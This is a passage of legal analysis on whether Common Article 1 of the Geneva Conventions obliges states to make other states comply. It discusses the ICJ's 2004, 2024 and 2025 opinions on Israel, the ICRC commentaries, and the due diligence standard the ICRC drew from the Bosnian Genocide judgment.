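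The drafting history gives some support. Kalshoven found nothing in it to suggest a duty on third states, but he thought the drafters chose "ensure respect" with civil wars in mind, and wanted rebels and whole populations to observe the rules. When the ICRC presented its draft in 1948, it said the new wording would make the Convention easier to implement, "especially in case of civil war".

That remark is weaker evidence than it looks, because it explained a draft phrase that is not in the final article, under which governments would give their undertakings "in the name of their peoples". Dörmann and Serralvo add that another draft article already dealt with civil wars, so "ensure respect" probably had a different purpose. They use this to argue for a duty towards other states, and do not suggest that the clause excludes civil wars.

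Schmitt and Watts argue that Common Article 1 applies only to international conflicts. In their view, "in all circumstances" kept its 1929 meaning, which did not extend the duty to civil wars. They see no sign that states later widened the phrase, and they find enough contrary practice to rule out a broader application. Protocol II, the treaty on civil wars, omits the clause, which is consistent with their view.

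They may well be right about what "in all circumstances" meant in 1929, but the case for including civil wars does not depend on that phrase. Common Article 3 is part of "the present Convention", and excluding it would require reading an exception into Common Article 1 that the text does not contain.

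## The duty to act on other states' violations: the Wall opinion

In its 2004 advisory opinion *Legal Consequences of the Construction of a Wall in the OPT*, usually called the Wall opinion, the International Court of Justice held that every party to the Fourth Convention, including those with no role in the conflict, must ensure that Israel complies with it. This went much further than the Court's holding in *Nicaragua* that a state must not encourage violations by others. The Wall opinion is the strongest judicial support for the positive duty, but the Court explained that duty in a single short paragraph.

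### The General Assembly's question

In the early 2000s Israel began building a barrier in and around the West Bank, which it described as protection against attacks on its civilians. By November 2003 it had finished or was building about 180 kilometres, including some 8.5 kilometres of concrete wall. The rest was a strip 50 to 70 metres wide with an electronic fence, a ditch, a patrol road and coils of barbed wire. Most of the route ran inside occupied territory rather than along the 1949 armistice line. If completed as planned, the barrier would leave 237,000 Palestinians living between it and that line.

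*Separate opinion of Judge Kooijmans* recounts how the matter reached the Court. In October 2003 a veto blocked a Security Council resolution on the barrier. Less than a week later the General Assembly took up the subject, and 144 states voted to condemn the construction as unlawful. On 8 December the Assembly asked the Court what legal consequences arose from the construction. The question mentioned Israel, the Fourth Convention and earlier UN resolutions, but not the duties of other states.

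Israel argued that the Court should not answer the question, and did not address what the legal consequences might be. Many other participants did, and some contended that the parties to the Fourth Convention had to take measures to ensure compliance with it. The Court therefore decided this point without argument from Israel, the state with the most reason to contest it.

The judges found, by fourteen votes to one, that the construction of the wall was contrary to international law. They held that Israel had breached the Palestinians' right to self-determination, several human rights treaties, and the Fourth Convention's rules on population transfer and the destruction of property. They said Israel had to stop building, dismantle the parts in occupied territory, return the land it had taken and pay compensation.

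### From Israel's breaches to other states' duties

The Court turned to other states in paragraph 154. It first observed that Israel had violated some obligations *erga omnes*, which are owed to all states and not only to the parties to a treaty. These included the duty to respect self-determination and certain rules of humanitarian law.

All of the Court's reasoning on Common Article 1 is in paragraph 158. The judges quoted the article and wrote that "it follows from that provision" that every party, "whether or not it is a party to a specific conflict", must ensure compliance with the Conventions' requirements. They did not discuss the drafting history, later practice or the possibility that "ensure respect" concerns only a state's own side.

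The Court set out four duties in paragraph 159 and included three of them in operative paragraph 3(D), the part of its answer that the judges voted on.

| Duty | Who owes it | Basis the Court gave | In 3(D)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not to recognise the illegal situation created by the wall | All states | Character and importance of the rights involved | Yes |
| Not to aid or assist in maintaining that situation | All states | The same | Yes |
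| To see that the wall's obstacles to Palestinian self-determination are removed | All states | The same, with a 1970 General Assembly declaration | No |
| To ensure that Israel complies with humanitarian law as set out in the Fourth Convention | Parties to the Fourth Convention | Common Article 1 | Yes |

The duty not to assist resembles the negative duty, but the Court did not derive it from Common Article 1 and applied it to all states, whatever treaties they had joined. Only the duty to ensure compliance depends on the disputed clause, so a government that rejects the external duty can still accept the rest of 3(D). The Court placed the duty to ensure compliance only on parties to the Convention. Every state has now joined, so this limit excludes nobody, but it shows that the judges treated the duty as a treaty promise and not as a general rule of international law.

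The Court's wording is also stronger than the treaty's. States promise to "ensure respect", whereas 3(D) obliges them "to ensure compliance by Israel". Read literally, this would put Norway or Peru in breach whenever Israel violated the Convention, however hard they had tried to prevent it. The judges probably did not mean that, but they did not explain what efforts would suffice. They said states must act "while respecting the United Nations Charter and international law", which rules out an armed attack to enforce the Convention. The ICRC tried to explain what efforts would suffice in its 2016 Commentary.

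Paragraph 3(D) passed by thirteen votes to two. Each judge had to accept or reject all three duties together, so the vote doesn't show how many judges supported each duty. Thomas Buergenthal, who voted against the paragraph, had opposed giving any opinion and voted against every part of the answer. Kooijmans, who also voted against it, agreed that the wall was illegal and supported every other operative paragraph.

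### Judge Kooijmans's objection

Kooijmans thought the Court did not need to discuss other states. The Assembly had modelled its question on the one behind the Court's 1971 opinion on Namibia, which South Africa was occupying unlawfully, but the 1971 question was expressly about the consequences for states. He accepted that the Court was free to address those consequences in 2004, but thought its conclusions then depended entirely on the quality of its reasoning.

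He found that reasoning weakest on Common Article 1. In paragraphs 46 to 50 of his opinion he complained that the Court did not say on what ground the article bound states outside a conflict. He then went through the places where it might have looked for one:

- The 1949 records did not help, as Kalshoven had shown.
- The ICRC had long read the article as covering other states' conduct, but its commentaries had no binding authority.
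- The conference that adopted Protocol I in 1977 repeated the clause without, in his view, ever dealing with its implications for third states.
- *Nicaragua* concerned a duty not to encourage violations, which he called "completely different" from a positive duty to secure compliance.

Kooijmans wrote that he was not in favour of a restrictive reading, but that he did not know whether the Court had stated the existing law correctly. He could not support its finding because it had given no argument for it.

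He also thought that a court's findings should affect the behaviour of those they address, and he could not see what individual states were supposed to do to make Israel comply, apart from diplomatic protests. He was equally puzzled by the duty of non-recognition. States can refuse to recognise an annexation because it is a legal claim, but it is harder to see how they could refuse to recognise the wall, which most of them had already condemned. Of the three duties in 3(D), he fully supported only the ban on assistance.

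### Judge Higgins's remarks

Rosalyn Higgins voted for 3(D), but in *Separate opinion of Judge Higgins* she disagreed with the Court's reasoning for it. In her view, the duties of other states had nothing to do with obligations *erga omnes*. The Court had first described such obligations in *Barcelona Traction* to identify which states have a legal interest in a breach, and it had not said that those states must act. The Lieber Institute finds the same gap between a right to object and a duty to object in the ICRC's argument.

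She considered the duties of non-recognition and non-assistance self-evident, since a finding by the UN's principal court that a situation is illegal ought to have some consequence. She called Common Article 1 "simply a provision in an almost universally ratified multilateral Convention". She too found no useful explanation of it in the 1949 conference records, and turned to Pictet's commentary on the Fourth Convention, which says that if one state fails in its obligations, the others "may, and should" try to bring it back into compliance.

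Higgins cited the authority that the majority had left out, but it does not fully support what they wrote. Pictet's "may" only permits states to act, and his "should" could mean either a legal duty or good advice. He also wrote that states should "endeavour" to bring about compliance, which is much less than ensuring it.

### Answers to Kooijmans

Some of the evidence Kooijmans wanted was elsewhere in the Wall opinion. While deciding whether the Fourth Convention applied to the occupied territory, which Israel disputed, the Court had quoted Security Council resolution 681 of December 1990, which called on the Convention's parties to ensure respect by Israel for its obligations "in accordance with article 1 thereof". The Court also cited a declaration the parties had adopted in December 2001, which also referred to Article 1.

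Both texts are good evidence that, well before 2004, important bodies took the article to cover other states' conduct. The Security Council's resolution is especially hard to square with a purely internal duty, since it was calling on other states to secure respect by Israel. But the judges used both only to show that the Convention applied, and did not mention them when they came to interpret Article 1. (A sceptic could also point out that to "call upon" states to do something is not necessarily to say that they were already obliged to do it.)

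Hill-Cawthorne argues mainly from later practice, but he also challenges Kooijmans's account of the conference that adopted Protocol I. He finds clear support in the conference's records for a duty concerning other states' conduct, and argues that the drafters saw several of the Protocol's specific enforcement articles as ways of ensuring respect. One example is Article 89, under which parties act jointly or individually in response to serious violations. Hill-Cawthorne says its purpose was to confirm that such action must comply with the UN Charter.

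If that is right, Kooijmans dismissed the 1977 conference too quickly. The records are weaker evidence of what states promised in 1949, though, and Hill-Cawthorne himself gives drafting history less weight than later practice.

Another reply relies on the verb "undertake" in Common Article 1. In *The Quest to End Genocide*, Salarian and Esmaeilpour defend the Court's reading partly by citing its 2007 judgment in Bosnia's case against Serbia, where the Court held that states that "undertake" to prevent genocide accept a real obligation and do not merely announce a purpose. This counters the view that Common Article 1 is only a solemn introduction, but it does not answer Kooijmans. He never doubted that states had undertaken something, but he questioned whose respect they had undertaken to ensure.

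These answers show that the Court's 2004 conclusion may have been correct for reasons it did not give, but they do not show that the Court reasoned well. A lawyer who cites the Wall opinion can therefore rely on the Court's considerable authority but has to find the arguments elsewhere.

### Comparison with Article 41

When Kooijmans looked for a rule that might explain 3(D), the nearest he could find was Article 41 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility. It deals with serious breaches of peremptory norms, which are rules so fundamental that states cannot agree to set them aside, such as the ban on genocide. A breach is serious if it involves a gross or systematic failure to comply. Article 41 then gives every other state three duties:

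- to cooperate with others to end the breach by lawful means
- not to recognise as lawful the situation that the breach has created
- not to aid or assist in maintaining that situation

The last two match the first two duties in 3(D) almost exactly. *Responsibility of Third States and International Organisations* (2024), an analysis by the humanitarian law centre of the Swedish organisation Diakonia, argues that the Court should have relied openly on peremptory norms instead of on obligations *erga omnes*, which are owed to all states. All peremptory norms create such obligations, but some of these obligations may not be peremptory. Diakonia's suggestion would give those two duties a sounder basis than the Court did, and it would meet Higgins's objection, because Article 41 imposes duties where *Barcelona Traction* only recognised an interest.

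It would not do the same for the duty to ensure compliance. Kooijmans pointed out that Article 41 calls for a joint and coordinated effort, preferably through the United Nations, and does not require each state to act alone. He thought this corresponded to operative paragraph 3(E), in which the Court asked the General Assembly and the Security Council to consider further action. The duty to ensure Israel's compliance, by contrast, falls on each party separately.

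The Court's reading of Common Article 1 also covers far more violations than Article 41. If an occupying army demolishes one farmhouse without any military need, it breaches the Fourth Convention. But a single demolition is hardly a gross or systematic breach of a peremptory norm, so Article 41 would not require other states to do anything. Under paragraph 158 of the Wall opinion, every party would have a duty to ensure that the occupier complied with the Convention. This breadth is probably the best reason to wish the Court had argued for its reading, because it is hard to believe that 190 governments must each respond to every such violation.

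### The opinion of July 2024

Twenty years after the Wall opinion, the International Court of Justice answered another question from the General Assembly. On 19 July 2024 it advised, by eleven votes to four, that Israel's continued presence in the Occupied Palestinian Territory was unlawful. This went well beyond the earlier opinion, which concerned the wall rather than the occupation as a whole.

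The Court did spell out what non-recognition involves, in paragraph 278, drawing on UN resolutions and its 1971 Namibia opinion. States must distinguish in their dealings between Israel and the occupied territory. They must not enter into treaties in which Israel purports to act for that territory, or into trade with Israel concerning the territory that may entrench its unlawful presence there. They must also take steps to prevent trade and investment that help maintain the illegal situation. This list largely answers Kooijmans's earlier objection that non-recognition was an obligation "without real substance".

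For example, the European Union requires goods from Israeli settlements to be labelled as such and denies them the lower tariffs that goods from Israel receive. Diakonia considers both measures progress but thinks they fall short of what the Court described.

The Court added no reasons for the duty to ensure compliance. The last sentence of paragraph 279 repeats almost word for word the 2004 formula that parties to the Fourth Convention must ensure Israel's compliance with humanitarian law, while respecting the Charter and international law. The Court did not quote Common Article 1 there or respond to Kooijmans, nor did it list required steps as it had just done for non-recognition.

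The operative part of the 2024 opinion also omits the duty to ensure compliance. Point 7, which passed by twelve votes to three, covers only non-recognition and non-assistance, so no judge had to vote on the duty, whereas every judge did in 2004.

The structure of the opinion suggests an ordinary explanation for this omission rather than a retreat from the duty. The Court considered the consequences for other states only in connection with the illegality of Israel's presence. It had decided that illegality under the rules on the use of force and self-determination, which it expressly separated from the humanitarian rules on how an occupier behaves. A duty to secure compliance with humanitarian law does not follow from the illegality of the occupation, and would exist even if the occupation were lawful. The judges therefore had good reason to leave it out of point 7, and they kept it in their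 reasoning. Still, a government that doubts the duty can fairly note that the Court has stated it twice but given reasons for it only once, in two sentences.

### The opinion of October 2025

The next request came after Israel passed laws against UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, in October 2024. In December the General Assembly asked the Court what obligations Israel had towards the United Nations, other organisations and third states working in the territory or seeking to send aid.

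The International Court of Justice's *Obligations of Israel in relation to the Presence and Activities* (2025) stressed that, unlike in the earlier requests, the Assembly had asked about Israel's obligations and not about the legal consequences of breaching them. The Court therefore declined to decide whether Israel had violated the law or what would follow if it had. The duty to ensure compliance had come up in 2004 and 2024 as one of those consequences, so the Court had no occasion to develop it in 2025.

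The opinion does discuss a more specific duty that the Fourth Convention places on every party. Under Article 59, if the people of an occupied territory are short of supplies, the occupier must agree to relief schemes by states or impartial organisations. All parties must let the consignments through and guarantee their protection. If trucks of flour have to cross a neighbouring country that has no part in the conflict, that country must let them pass, though it may search them and set their times and routes.

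Both sides of the argument about Common Article 1 can cite provisions like Article 59. Sceptics say that the drafters were explicit when they wanted to bind states outside a conflict, so the vague words "ensure respect" should not be read as binding them generally. Hill-Cawthorne replies that a few precise duties are compatible with a broader, less precise one in the opening article. The reply is logically sound, but Article 59 shows that the drafters could describe the duties of outside states clearly when they wanted to.

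Just Security's *The ICJ's Advisory Opinion on Israel's Obligations Towards UNRWA* highlights a declaration from the 2025 proceedings in which Judge Sarah Cleveland discussed the duties of armed groups such as Hamas and emphasised that these duties are not reciprocal.

### What states did

The parties to the Fourth Convention had begun to act together on the occupied territory before the Wall opinion. On 15 July 1999 they met in Geneva for a conference on measures to enforce the Convention in the territory, and issued a statement that it applied there, including in East Jerusalem. When they reconvened on 5 December 2001, they repeated this and invoked Article 1. Their declaration reminded the parties attending, the parties to the conflict, and Israel as the occupying power of their obligations. The declaration is some of the clearest evidence that states have treated Common Article 1 as a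 reason to concern themselves with another party's conduct, though a reminder is a very mild form of enforcement.

The General Assembly endorsed the Wall opinion by an overwhelming majority in July 2004, according to MERIP's *World Court's Ruling on Wall Speaks with Utmost Clarity* (2004). What such votes show about the meaning of Common Article 1 is a separate question. Fanack's *International Law and the Wall* reports that construction continued after the opinion, and in 2024 the Court was still advising Israel to dismantle the parts of the wall in occupied territory.

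Switzerland, which handles the Conventions' formalities as their depositary, convened the parties again in December 2014. Israel and the United States stayed away, and the parties that attended adopted another declaration on the Convention's application to the territory.

After the 2024 opinion, the General Assembly adopted a more ambitious plan. On 18 September 2024 it demanded that Israel end its unlawful presence within twelve months. It also invited Switzerland to convene, within six months, a new conference of the parties on measures to enforce the Fourth Convention in the territory. Israel did not meet the Assembly's deadline. In October 2025, a month after the deadline passed, the Court found that Israel's control over Gaza had grown significantly since October 2023.

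Switzerland scheduled the conference for 7 March 2025 and cancelled it the day before, because the parties could not agree on a final declaration. The Conventions have no standing assembly that could have taken over. Protocol I provides for meetings of its parties, but Hill-Cawthorne notes that these are for general problems, not particular conflicts or violations. If the Court is right about Common Article 1, each state still had its own duty to act after the cancellation, but had to decide alone what that duty required.

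## How much a state must do: the ICRC's 2016 commentary

The ICRC's updated Commentary on the First Convention, published in March 2016, gives the fullest guidance on what the duty requires. Its chapter on Article 1 covers what a state must do at home, what it must not help others to do, and how hard it must try to stop their violations. Later volumes keep this framework, with some changes.

### Two readings of "ensure respect"

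In paragraph 120, the ICRC describes two approaches. Under the first, each state promised to take all necessary measures to secure respect only by its own organs and by private individuals under its jurisdiction. Under the second, it must also secure respect by other states and by armed groups. The ICRC adopts the second, which it calls the prevailing view.

The paragraph gives little support for that description. It cites Pictet's 1952 commentary, the *Nicaragua* judgment and Rule 144 of the ICRC's study of customary law. The ICRC itself produced the commentary and the study, and *Nicaragua* was about encouraging violations, not failing to stop them. The chapter later gives a longer list of what states have said and done.

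The ICRC points out in a footnote that the French original of Pictet's 1952 commentary has a verb meaning "must" where the English has "should", so he evidently thought he was describing a legal duty.

### The duty at home

The chapter first covers the internal duty. The ICRC takes "ensure" in its dictionary sense, to make certain that something happens, and concludes that a state must start in peacetime. The Conventions themselves require states to teach the rules to their soldiers, exchange official translations and implementing laws, punish breaches and stop misuse of the red cross emblem. The ICRC adds measures that it considers implied or customary, such as supervising how soldiers carry out orders and giving commanders legal advisers. It quotes Pictet's warning that a government cannot give instructions to a few officials and leave them to arrange the details as they please.

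A state is directly responsible for what its soldiers do, but it cannot control every civilian. The ICRC therefore asks it to exercise due diligence with regard to private people, including those in territory it occupies. How much that requires depends on whether the state could foresee the violation, what it knew, how serious the violation was, what means it had, and how much influence it had over the people involved.

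The West Bank illustrates this. EJIL: Talk! reports that the 2025 Commentary holds states responsible for structural failures of protection, including regular inaction. The blog compares this with an August 2025 report by a UN commission of inquiry, which found that many settler attacks on Palestinians were carried out by settler-soldiers or took place while Israeli forces looked on. An occupying power might plausibly claim that it could not have foreseen one attack on a remote farm, but it has no such excuse when its own soldiers are present and do nothing.

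### Help that a state must withhold

The ICRC defends the negative duty by arguing that it would be contradictory to oblige a state to make its own army respect the Conventions while letting it help another army violate them. Besides the rule on multinational operations, the ICRC derives from this argument a rule that a state must not transfer weapons if it expects, based on the facts or past patterns, that the recipient will use them to violate the Conventions.

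This duty is stricter than the positive one. A state cannot excuse a forbidden weapons delivery by showing that it also protested, sent trainers and voted for the relevant resolutions. It fully controls whether it sends the weapons, so the law can require a result.

### The duty to prevent and stop violations

The positive duty, which the chapter takes up around paragraph 164, requires a state to use its influence to bring a violator back to compliance. The duty applies before any violation if there is a foreseeable risk of one, during violations, and afterwards to prevent more. Dormann and Serralvo had reached the same conclusion about prevention in their 2014 article.

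This duty requires only due diligence, because no state controls what another state's army does. A state may choose its own methods, as long as they are adequate.

The ICRC names only gravity, available means and influence as factors for this external duty. Foreseeability and knowledge are in the earlier list about private people, but they matter here too, since a state can hardly prevent something it has no reason to expect.

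**Gravity.** The more serious a violation is, the more effort a state should make to stop it, and the more harm to its own interests it should accept. The ICRC does not rank violations, but the Conventions contain rules on prisoners' letters as well as rules against killing prisoners, and a government could reasonably ignore a report of delayed letters in a distant war. This factor partly answers the worry that the Wall opinion obliges 190 governments to respond to every breach, because a government may need to do almost nothing about a minor breach by a state it cannot influence.

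**Foreseeability.** An army's past conduct is the usual evidence of what it will do next. The EJIL: Talk! article, written by a member of the UN fact-finding mission for Sudan, argues that the findings of human rights investigators also help to make violations foreseeable. The mission invoked Article 1 when it recommended that states extend the arms embargo on Darfur to all of Sudan and halt material support to the warring parties. A government that kept supplying one of those parties after such a report would find it difficult to claim that it could not have foreseen further violations.

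**Knowledge** is the information a state has or ought to have, as distinct from foreseeability, which concerns what is likely to happen. If only actual knowledge counted, a government could protect itself by not reading its embassy's reports. The 2025 Commentary prevents this by requiring states to assess allegations of serious violations.

**Available means.** A wealthy state with a large diplomatic service can do more than a poor one. The ICRC gives an example from a different part of the law. In 2003 a claims commission accepted that Eritrea and Ethiopia could not yet give prisoners of war the medical care that a developed country would, but held that lack of money did not excuse care below the legal minimum.

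The external duty has no such minimum. The lawyer Hans-Peter Gasser, whom the ICRC cites as taking a more cautious view, comes closest to supplying one. He thinks a third state must at least examine the situation and consider in good faith whether to act, which any government is able to do.

**Influence** is probably the factor that most distinguishes one state's duty from another's. The ICRC considers the duty particularly strong between partners in joint operations. A state that finances, equips, arms or trains an army, or plans operations with it, is in a unique position to affect how that army behaves. A state that hands detainees to another state should monitor what happens to them and intervene if necessary. One author the ICRC quotes gives the example of the United States in Iraq, where its strong diplomatic and military presence allowed follow-up visits and talks about detainees'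 treatment.

### The Bosnian Genocide judgment

The ICRC modelled this standard on the International Court of Justice's February 2007 judgment in Bosnia's case against Serbia. In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 Muslim men and boys at Srebrenica. The Court held that this was genocide, but that the killings were not legally Serbia's own acts and that Serbia was not complicit in them. It still found that Serbia had breached its duty under the 1948 Genocide Convention to prevent genocide, because Serbia had close political, military and financial ties with the killers, had good reason to know of the danger, and could not show that it had done anything to avert it.

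The Court explained that this duty is one of conduct. In the UN Human Rights Council's (2016) summary of the judgment, a state need not succeed in preventing genocide, but it must use "all means reasonably available" to it. The ICRC also quotes the Court's test for breach, under which a state is responsible if it manifestly failed to take measures within its power that might have helped prevent genocide. That power depends largely on the state's capacity to influence the perpetrators, which in turn depends on its distance from the events and the strength of its political and other links with the perpetrators.

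The Court also ruled that a state cannot defend itself by proving that its efforts would have failed, because the combined efforts of several states might have succeeded. Without this rule, nearly every small state could claim that nothing it did would make a difference.

The ICRC calls the duty under Common Article 1 similar to the duty to prevent genocide under the Genocide Convention. The comparison is helpful, but several features of the Genocide Convention duty do not apply to Common Article 1.

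The Court said that it was not laying down a rule for every treaty that contains a duty to prevent something. Just Security's *Geneva Convention III Commentary* (2020), an essay on the ICRC's volume on prisoners of war, makes the same objection to borrowing the standard. The Genocide Convention also expressly commits states "to prevent and to punish" a crime, whereas Common Article 1 does not mention prevention or specify whose respect a state must ensure. The judgment can therefore help explain how demanding the external duty is, if it exists, but cannot prove that it exists.

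The Genocide Convention also deals with a single crime, which is rare and extremely grave, so it is reasonable to demand that states use every lawful means against it. The Geneva Conventions contain hundreds of rules, and armies break some of them in every war. The same demand would be excessive for most of these violations, so how much a state must do under Common Article 1 has to depend much more on the gravity of the violation than it did in the Court's judgment.

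Finally, the Court held that a state breaches the duty to prevent genocide only if genocide takes place. The ICRC does not address whether the same is true under Common Article 1. Suppose a government ignores clear warnings that its ally is about to execute prisoners, but the ally changes its mind. If the Court's rule applied, the government would not have breached Common Article 1.

The judgment's treatment of compensation probably does carry over. Bosnia received none for the failure to prevent the massacre, because nobody could show that Serbian efforts would have stopped it. A third state with less influence than Serbia would be even less likely to owe any, so a finding of breach would mostly harm its reputation.

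### The measures, and their legal limits

Judge Kooijmans complained in 2004 that he could not see what a state should do apart from making diplomatic protests. The ICRC answers with a list of 17 measures a state can take alone, many of which states can also take together. The table groups most of them.

| Kind of measure | Examples from the ICRC's list |
|---|---|
| Diplomacy | Raising compliance in talks, protesting in confidence, condemning violations in public |
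| Legal help | Training the warring parties in the rules, or supporting others who do |
| Conditions on joint operations | Cooperating only if the partner complies, planning together to avoid violations, a commander stepping in when a partner is about to attack civilians unlawfully |
| Inquiries and meetings | Asking for a fact-finding inquiry or a meeting of the parties to the Conventions |
| Unfriendly but lawful acts (retorsion) | Breaking off negotiations, declining to renew trade privileges, cutting voluntary aid |
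| Countermeasures | Arms embargoes, trade and financial sanctions, flight bans, suspending cooperation agreements |
| Arms sales | Attaching conditions to transfers, limiting them or refusing them |
| Institutions and courts | Going to the Security Council, the General Assembly or the International Court of Justice, and helping to prosecute suspects |

States have used some of these measures. In 2009 the Security Council allowed UN peacekeepers in the Democratic Republic of the Congo to support army operations only if the army complied with humanitarian law and planned the operations jointly with them. In a 2005 case between Congo and Uganda at the International Court of Justice, Judge Bruno Simma wrote that Uganda had a right, and in fact a duty, to complain to the Court about the mistreatment of people at an airport in Congo, whether or not they were Ugandan. He thought going to court was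 among the most constructive ways to ensure respect.

Other measures the ICRC suggests have little practical use. For instance, a neutral state could act as a Protecting Power, which looks after one belligerent's interests in the other's territory, but according to Just Security, no state has formally done so since the Falklands War of 1982. The fact-finding commission set up under Protocol I can act only if the accused state accepts its authority.

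The ICRC holds that Common Article 1 does not permit a state to ensure respect by means that international law otherwise forbids. In particular, it does not justify the use of force. An invasion to stop the shooting of prisoners needs a basis in the UN Charter, such as self-defence or Security Council authorisation. A state also may not mistreat captured soldiers to pressure their government. Neutral states have the same duty to ensure respect, but they must still treat both sides as the law of neutrality requires.

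A state that cuts voluntary aid is engaging in retorsion, which breaks no obligation and needs no legal justification. Suspending aid that a treaty obliges it to give would normally be a breach, and is lawful only as a valid countermeasure. The International Law Commission deliberately left open whether a state not itself injured by the violation may take countermeasures. The ICRC lists only "lawful" countermeasures, which is correct but gives a cautious government little guidance on sanctions.

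The ICRC rejects the argument that outside pressure is unlawful interference in a state's internal affairs, even in a civil war, because each state owes its obligations under the Conventions to all the other parties. It also finds no rule that states must try collective action first, so a government can act alone while the Security Council is deadlocked.

### Three states facing the same violations

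Suppose state B is at war with state C and shells three of C's civilian hospitals within two months. The hospitals had no military use, and UN investigators publish the evidence. The violations are equally grave no matter which state assesses them, but other states differ in what they know and what they can do.

**The coalition partner** fights alongside B. It trained B's gunners, supplies drone footage and has officers in B's operations room who see target lists before anyone fires. It is a party to the war rather than a third state, but on the ICRC's reading the external duty covers allies too. It has the best information and the most influence, so it has to do the most. Its officers should object to any hospital on a list, press B to adopt a shared list of protected sites, and intervene if a strike is imminent. Its government should make further cooperation depend on B's compliance. If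 B persists, the partner must stay out of any operation it expects to hit a hospital. This requirement comes from the negative duty, so the partner's earlier efforts do not excuse taking part.

**The arms supplier** is at peace and sells B artillery shells every month. It never sees the target lists, but after the UN report it can no longer assume that B uses the shells lawfully. It has to assess the risk and withhold shells it expects B to fire at hospitals.

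Stopping deliveries may satisfy the negative duty without satisfying the positive one. If B has six months of shells in stock, a supplier that quietly lets the contract lapse avoids contributing to the violations but has not used its influence. It should tell B that sales will resume only if the attacks stop, and perhaps ask other suppliers to take the same position. If B then finds a seller that does not set this condition, the first supplier has lost its influence and has probably done what it could.

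**The distant state** is small, has no embassy in B and hardly trades with it. It can write to B's government, join a public statement, vote for a General Assembly resolution and contribute to an investigation. Nobody could reasonably expect it to impose trade sanctions, because they would have no noticeable effect on B.

If the distant state does nothing, it is probably in breach on a literal reading of the ICRC's standard, because it could have sent a letter. But it is hard to imagine a court calling this a manifest failure. Gasser's minimum suits such a state better. Under it, the government should look at the evidence and decide in good faith whether it can do anything useful.

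If B shells a fourth hospital after all three states have made reasonable efforts, none of them has breached the positive duty.

### The 2017, 2020 and 2025 editions

The 2017 volume on the Second Convention and the 2020 volume on the Third repeated the analysis with few changes. Just Security cites the scholar Heieck, who argues that all three volumes adopt the due diligence standard of the Bosnian Genocide judgment.

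In 2020 the ICRC notably changed how it presented the opposition to its reading. In 2016 it had called that reading the prevailing view and written that some people questioned the legal nature of the positive duty. By 2020 the United States and other governments had objected, and in paragraph 202 the ICRC acknowledged "disagreement". It kept its conclusion, arguing in paragraph 205 that the open wording of Common Article 1 was not enough to deny that a legal obligation exists. The wording is indeed compatible with a legal obligation, but it does not by itself establish one.

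The 2025 Commentary on the Fourth Convention covers the article in paragraphs 187 to 253. According to EJIL: Talk!, it applies the same framework to the protection of civilians and gives guidance on how a state should carry out its task. Under paragraphs 227 and 228, a state should assess the risks before it provides support such as weapons, training or intelligence. The extent of the duty depends on a state's knowledge, influence and capacity to act (paragraph 241). The ICRC also cites a UN policy under which UN bodies check the human rights record of national security forces before supporting them.

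Much of this was already in the 2016 chapter. In a footnote, the ICRC required a proper assessment before any arms transfer and cited the same UN policy. Such an assessment is a definite task that a supplier can complete before the first delivery and keep records of.

### Whether anyone could tell when a state is in breach

Just Security objects that the ICRC lists factors but gives no test for applying them to other states' violations. It contrasts this with *Osman v. UK*, in which the European Court of Human Rights held that the police's duty to protect someone from a private attacker begins only when the authorities know, or ought to know, of a "real and immediate risk" to that person's life. The ICRC sets no comparable threshold for when a government's duty regarding another country's army begins.

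The essay also repeats a warning that a general duty of due diligence could have a "chilling effect". Governments already press their partners to obey the law, partly as a matter of policy. If they thought a court might examine whether they had pressed hard enough, some might become more guarded or get less involved.

The ICRC concedes that the content of the positive duty is hard to define in the abstract, but argues that this does not disprove the duty, and expects the content to become more concrete over the coming decades. That reasoning is sound, since many legal systems use standards as open as "reasonable care". But those standards became clearer because courts applied them to thousands of accidents, whereas cases on Common Article 1 are rare and states have been reluctant to create another forum. According to Just Security, negotiations between 2011 and 2019 failed to produce agreement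 even on regular meetings about compliance with humanitarian law.

The Bosnian Genocide judgment is a stronger reply. The Court did not need to decide exactly how much Serbia should have done, because Serbia could not show that it had done anything. A standard of manifest failure can therefore identify the worst cases. The requirement to assess risks beforehand helps with some others, since a supplier that never looked into credible reports of hospital attacks is plainly at fault. The cases in between remain uncertain. If a supplier protests twice in private and stops selling shells but keeps selling trucks, lawyers applying the ICRC's factors in good faith could reach different answers.

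The other complaint, made in Just Security, is that the positive duty has practical value only for well-resourced states that can impose sanctions or that sit on the Security Council. That is somewhat overstated, because small states can vote, protest and prosecute, and the Court's reasoning about combined efforts gives them a reason to do so. But the duty weighs most on states with money, allies and arms customers.

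Much of this is defensible. If every state had the same duty, it would either be impossible for the distant state in the example to meet or require almost nothing of the coalition partner. The partner also chose to train B's gunners, so it is fair to expect it to care about what they hit.

The argument is less convincing when a state did not seek its influence in order to take part in a war. A state with a very large economy has some influence over nearly every government, so it would owe some effort in nearly every war. The standard may also reward states for staying uninvolved, because a state that never trains foreign soldiers has little influence over them and therefore a lighter duty, even though its training might have prevented violations. The ICRC partly addresses this problem by requiring a partner to opt out only of particular unlawful operations, not of the whole alliance.

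Under the ICRC's reading, the states that would have to do the most are also among those whose agreement would help most to settle the law. One of them is the United States, the world's largest arms exporter, which rejects that reading.

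## Is the duty about other states' conduct really law?

The International Court of Justice and the ICRC have both concluded that a state at peace must try to stop other states from violating the Conventions, but neither can create such a duty, which exists only if the parties to the Conventions accepted it. Lawyers determine whether they did by using the rules of interpretation in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which they apply even to states that have not joined it, such as the United States.

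Under Article 31, the general rule, a treaty is interpreted from its words in their context, its purpose, the parties' later agreements and practice, and other relevant rules of international law. Article 32 adds "supplementary means", mainly the record of the negotiations. These can confirm a meaning reached under Article 31, but they can determine the meaning only if Article 31 leaves it unclear or leads to an absurd result.

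### The text and its purpose

Common Article 1 does not specify whose respect a state must ensure. In *Ensuring Respect for the Geneva Conventions* (2020), Robson, then legal counsellor at Britain's mission to the UN in Geneva, argues that this omission favours the internal reading, because states rarely guarantee one another's performance and normally say so in the treaty when they do. She adds that when scholars ask whether a rebel group can "ensure respect" for basic humanitarian norms, everyone understands them to mean whether its leaders can control their own fighters.

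Her example shows only that the phrase can have the narrow meaning. Schmitt and Watts cite the 1989 Convention on the Rights of the Child, in which states undertake to ensure respect for rules of humanitarian law "applicable to them in armed conflicts". They read this as confirming that the duty falls only on states at war. One could as easily infer the opposite, because the drafters would not have needed the extra words if "ensure respect" already had that limit.

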